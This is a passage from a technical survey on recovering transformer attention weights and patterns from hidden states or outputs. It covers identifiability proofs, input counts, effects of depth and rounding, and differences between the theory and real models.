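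Some ambiguity also remains even with perfect data. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, point out that when heads share the same M, the model can divide their combined output among them in any proportion. This matters little for recovering the attention patterns, because heads with the same M have the same pattern. If two such heads have opposite W matrices, their outputs always cancel, so their pattern is undetectable but also has no effect.

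In their main experiments, Sarangi and colleagues address an easier problem, predicting a small network's test accuracy from its responses to test inputs. For transformers trained on images of digits, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.920 with hidden states and 0.898 with final outputs only. For transformers that classify news articles, it was 0.916 and 0.885. Hidden states evidently carry information about a network beyond what its final outputs provide, but these tests didn't involve recovering attention patterns.

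### Working from final outputs alone

Many researchers can't see a model's internal states. Bhattamishra and colleagues studied this situation for a single head whose output is one number. Their method again starts with single-token inputs, then uses two-token inputs, for which the softmax reduces to a simple function of the difference between two scores. Inverting that function recovers the difference, the same step as going from an output of 1.5 to a score difference of ln 3. Each two-token input gives one equation about M, so the method needs d² of them, plus d single-token inputs. If M has a low rank r, a randomized version needs a number of inputs proportional to r × d.

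| What the researcher wants to recover | What they see | Test inputs for d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| One head whose W has full rank | The output vector of every token | 4,097 |
| One head with a single number as output | That number | 16,781,312 |
| Any number of layers with 32 heads each | States at every depth | 266,241 |
| 32 layers with 32 heads each | The final output vectors | About 4.2 billion |

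Bhattamishra and colleagues also found a way to handle feed-forward blocks that use a ReLU and have no bias terms. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The researcher runs an input X, then runs it again with the sign of every state reversed. Each score depends on two states, so the two sign changes cancel and the pattern stays the same, but the head's output changes sign. Subtracting the second run's final output from the first's removes the effect of the ReLU, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The difference behaves like the output of a single attention head, so the original method can recover its M. The sign-reversal method doesn't work for the gated feed-forward blocks in Llama-style models, which multiply two projections of the state.

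Depth causes a different difficulty. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) studies stacks of single-head layers without skip connections, so each layer's output replaces the state instead of adding to it. For almost all weights, the final output as a function of the input determines the scores, and therefore the attention patterns, in every layer. But the influence of later layers can be extremely small.

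For example, if two tokens have states 1.1 and 0.9, and M and W are both 1, the layer's outputs are 1.011 and 1.009. The average moves by about 0.01, and the researcher learns about this layer's scores from that change. The gap between the tokens shrinks from 0.2 to 0.002, so the next layer receives two almost identical tokens, and its attention weights have very little effect on its output. In general, if the tokens start a small distance ε from their average, the first four layers move the average by amounts proportional to ε², ε⁶, ε¹⁸ and ε⁵⁴. If one layer makes all the tokens identical whatever the input, the researcher can't learn anything about the scores in later layers.

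Konda also calculated how the effect of each layer's weights depends on the size of the query and key matrices when those matrices are small. Halving all the matrices halves the effect of changes to the first layer's weights, but divides the effect of changes to the fourth layer's by 2⁵³, or about 9 quadrillion. In a three-layer test, a standard calculation in 64-bit arithmetic detected only 40 of the 52 independent ways in which the weights affect the output. In another test, where only one number in the last layer was unknown, the typical error in estimating it grew from 0.5 to 131 per cent when the noise in the output rose from 1.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.57 × 10⁻⁷.

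These results probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary transformers. Skip connections keep each token's own state in the stream, which can stop the tokens from becoming alike, and Konda defers models with skip connections, several heads or trained weights to later work. A researcher who can overwrite states at any depth can also avoid the problem by giving each layer well-separated inputs.

### Differences between the proofs and real models

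Sarangi and colleagues' model leaves out feed-forward blocks, normalization, positional encoding, causal masks and skip connections. Some of these would be easy to handle with write access. To remove the effect of the skip connection, one can subtract the state before an attention block from the state after it. The feed-forward block doesn't interfere if the software exposes the state between it and the attention block.

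With a causal mask, only the last token can read from all the others, so the researcher needs a separate input for each reading state instead of one short input for the whole pattern. Normalization lets the researcher choose the direction of a state but not its length. That seems manageable for a single head, since W and M can absorb the learned scales. The three-token method would need more work because it depends on enlarging part of one state while leaving the rest unchanged.

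Rotary encoding gives each head a different M for every distance between two tokens. In a head with 64-coordinate queries and keys, each M is a weighted sum of the same 64 matrices. This is because the encoding rotates 32 pairs of coordinates, and each pair contributes one matrix weighted by the cosine of its angle and one weighted by the sine. If the researcher knows the rotation speeds, measuring M at 64 distances could be enough to calculate it at all others. In practice, this calculation could be very sensitive to error because the slowest pairs hardly rotate between nearby positions.

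Other changes to attention undermine the method's first step. In the gpt-oss models, the learned bias in the softmax takes part of the attention, so a lone token's share is less than 1 and depends on M, and the output isn't simply W x. Gated heads raise a similar problem because the gate changes the output even for a single token.

### Rounding errors

The proofs of exact recovery assume exact outputs, and taking logarithms of shares can magnify small errors. Suppose the values are again 1 and 3, but the second position's share is 0.001. The output is 1.002, and the true score difference is about 6.9. In bfloat16, 1.002 rounds to 1, so the researcher would conclude that the second position's share is zero, which would require an infinite score difference.

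Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid such extreme shares by scaling their test inputs so that the scores stay close together. They then prove that small errors in the output cause only small errors in M, but the proof requires very accurate outputs. For example, suppose that d = 4,096, the norm of M is at most 10, and the nonzero coordinates of the vector that turns states into outputs are at least 0.01 in size. To guarantee M to within 0.1, the proof requires outputs accurate to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is thousands of times finer than 32-bit numbers near 1 can represent. Less accurate outputs may also work, because the proof gives only a sufficient condition, but bfloat16 states are very far from meeting that condition.

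Repeating the measurement on the same input may not help, because if the model always rounds the same way, the error will be the same each time. Fitting M to many different inputs should average out some of the error, as long as the errors aren't systematic.

### Inputs limited to real text

The proofs may differ most from residual-only access in their choice of inputs. The single-head method uses a zero vector and vectors along the coordinate axes, which are unlikely to be embeddings of real tokens. The theorem for several heads allows almost any vectors, but a vocabulary is finite, so all of its embeddings could in principle be exceptions.

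In the first layer, real tokens may still be enough. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, so their embeddings can supply 4,096 independent directions. A researcher with read access can run many single-token texts, record the states before and after the attention block, and solve for the sum of the heads' W matrices. Texts of two or three tokens then give information about the attention scores.

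Reconstruction is harder in deeper layers, partly because of attention sinks. In Llama-style models, first tokens end up with nearly identical normalized states, so in the middle layers, one-token texts would all give almost the same equation. Overwriting the first token's state with other vectors would solve this, but it requires write access. A researcher who can only read states would have to use later positions, where each head splits its attention in unknown proportions.

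The recovery proofs thus assume something close to write access to the states at every depth, which read access to ordinary text does not provide. With write access, a researcher can do more than measure the summed influence of one position on another. If they recover M and W for each head, they can calculate where that head attends on untested texts.

### Training a model to predict attention

A researcher could train a network to predict attention instead of solving for the weights. If the training examples are true attention patterns, someone needs access to the patterns or to the weights that produce them. Hayes and colleagues' programs and Jermyn and colleagues' pairs of features both relied on known patterns in this way. Once trained, such a predictor can replace further access to the patterns, but it can't be the original source of information about a model whose patterns are hidden.

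A predictor trained on an open model might give a rough estimate of a closed model's attention. It probably couldn't take the closed model's states as input directly, because models use their coordinates differently, even when only the random seed differs. Predicting from the text looks more promising, since average attention was similar across open models on Chlenski and colleagues' prompts, though those prompts all shared one layout. But a good estimate of average attention wouldn't show what any one head does.

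Without the true patterns, a replacement for the attention layer has to be trained on the changes in the states. Lorsa is trained this way, but Sarangi and colleagues' theorem assumes that the fitted model has the same form as the original, so it doesn't apply to Lorsa's thousands of small heads. A replacement with the original number of heads and the original ranks would be closer to meeting that assumption. Researchers could test this on an open model by training the replacement on states alone and comparing its patterns with the true ones. The training texts would need to include many very short inputs, because on long texts a replacement can match the states almost perfectly while attending to the wrong positions.
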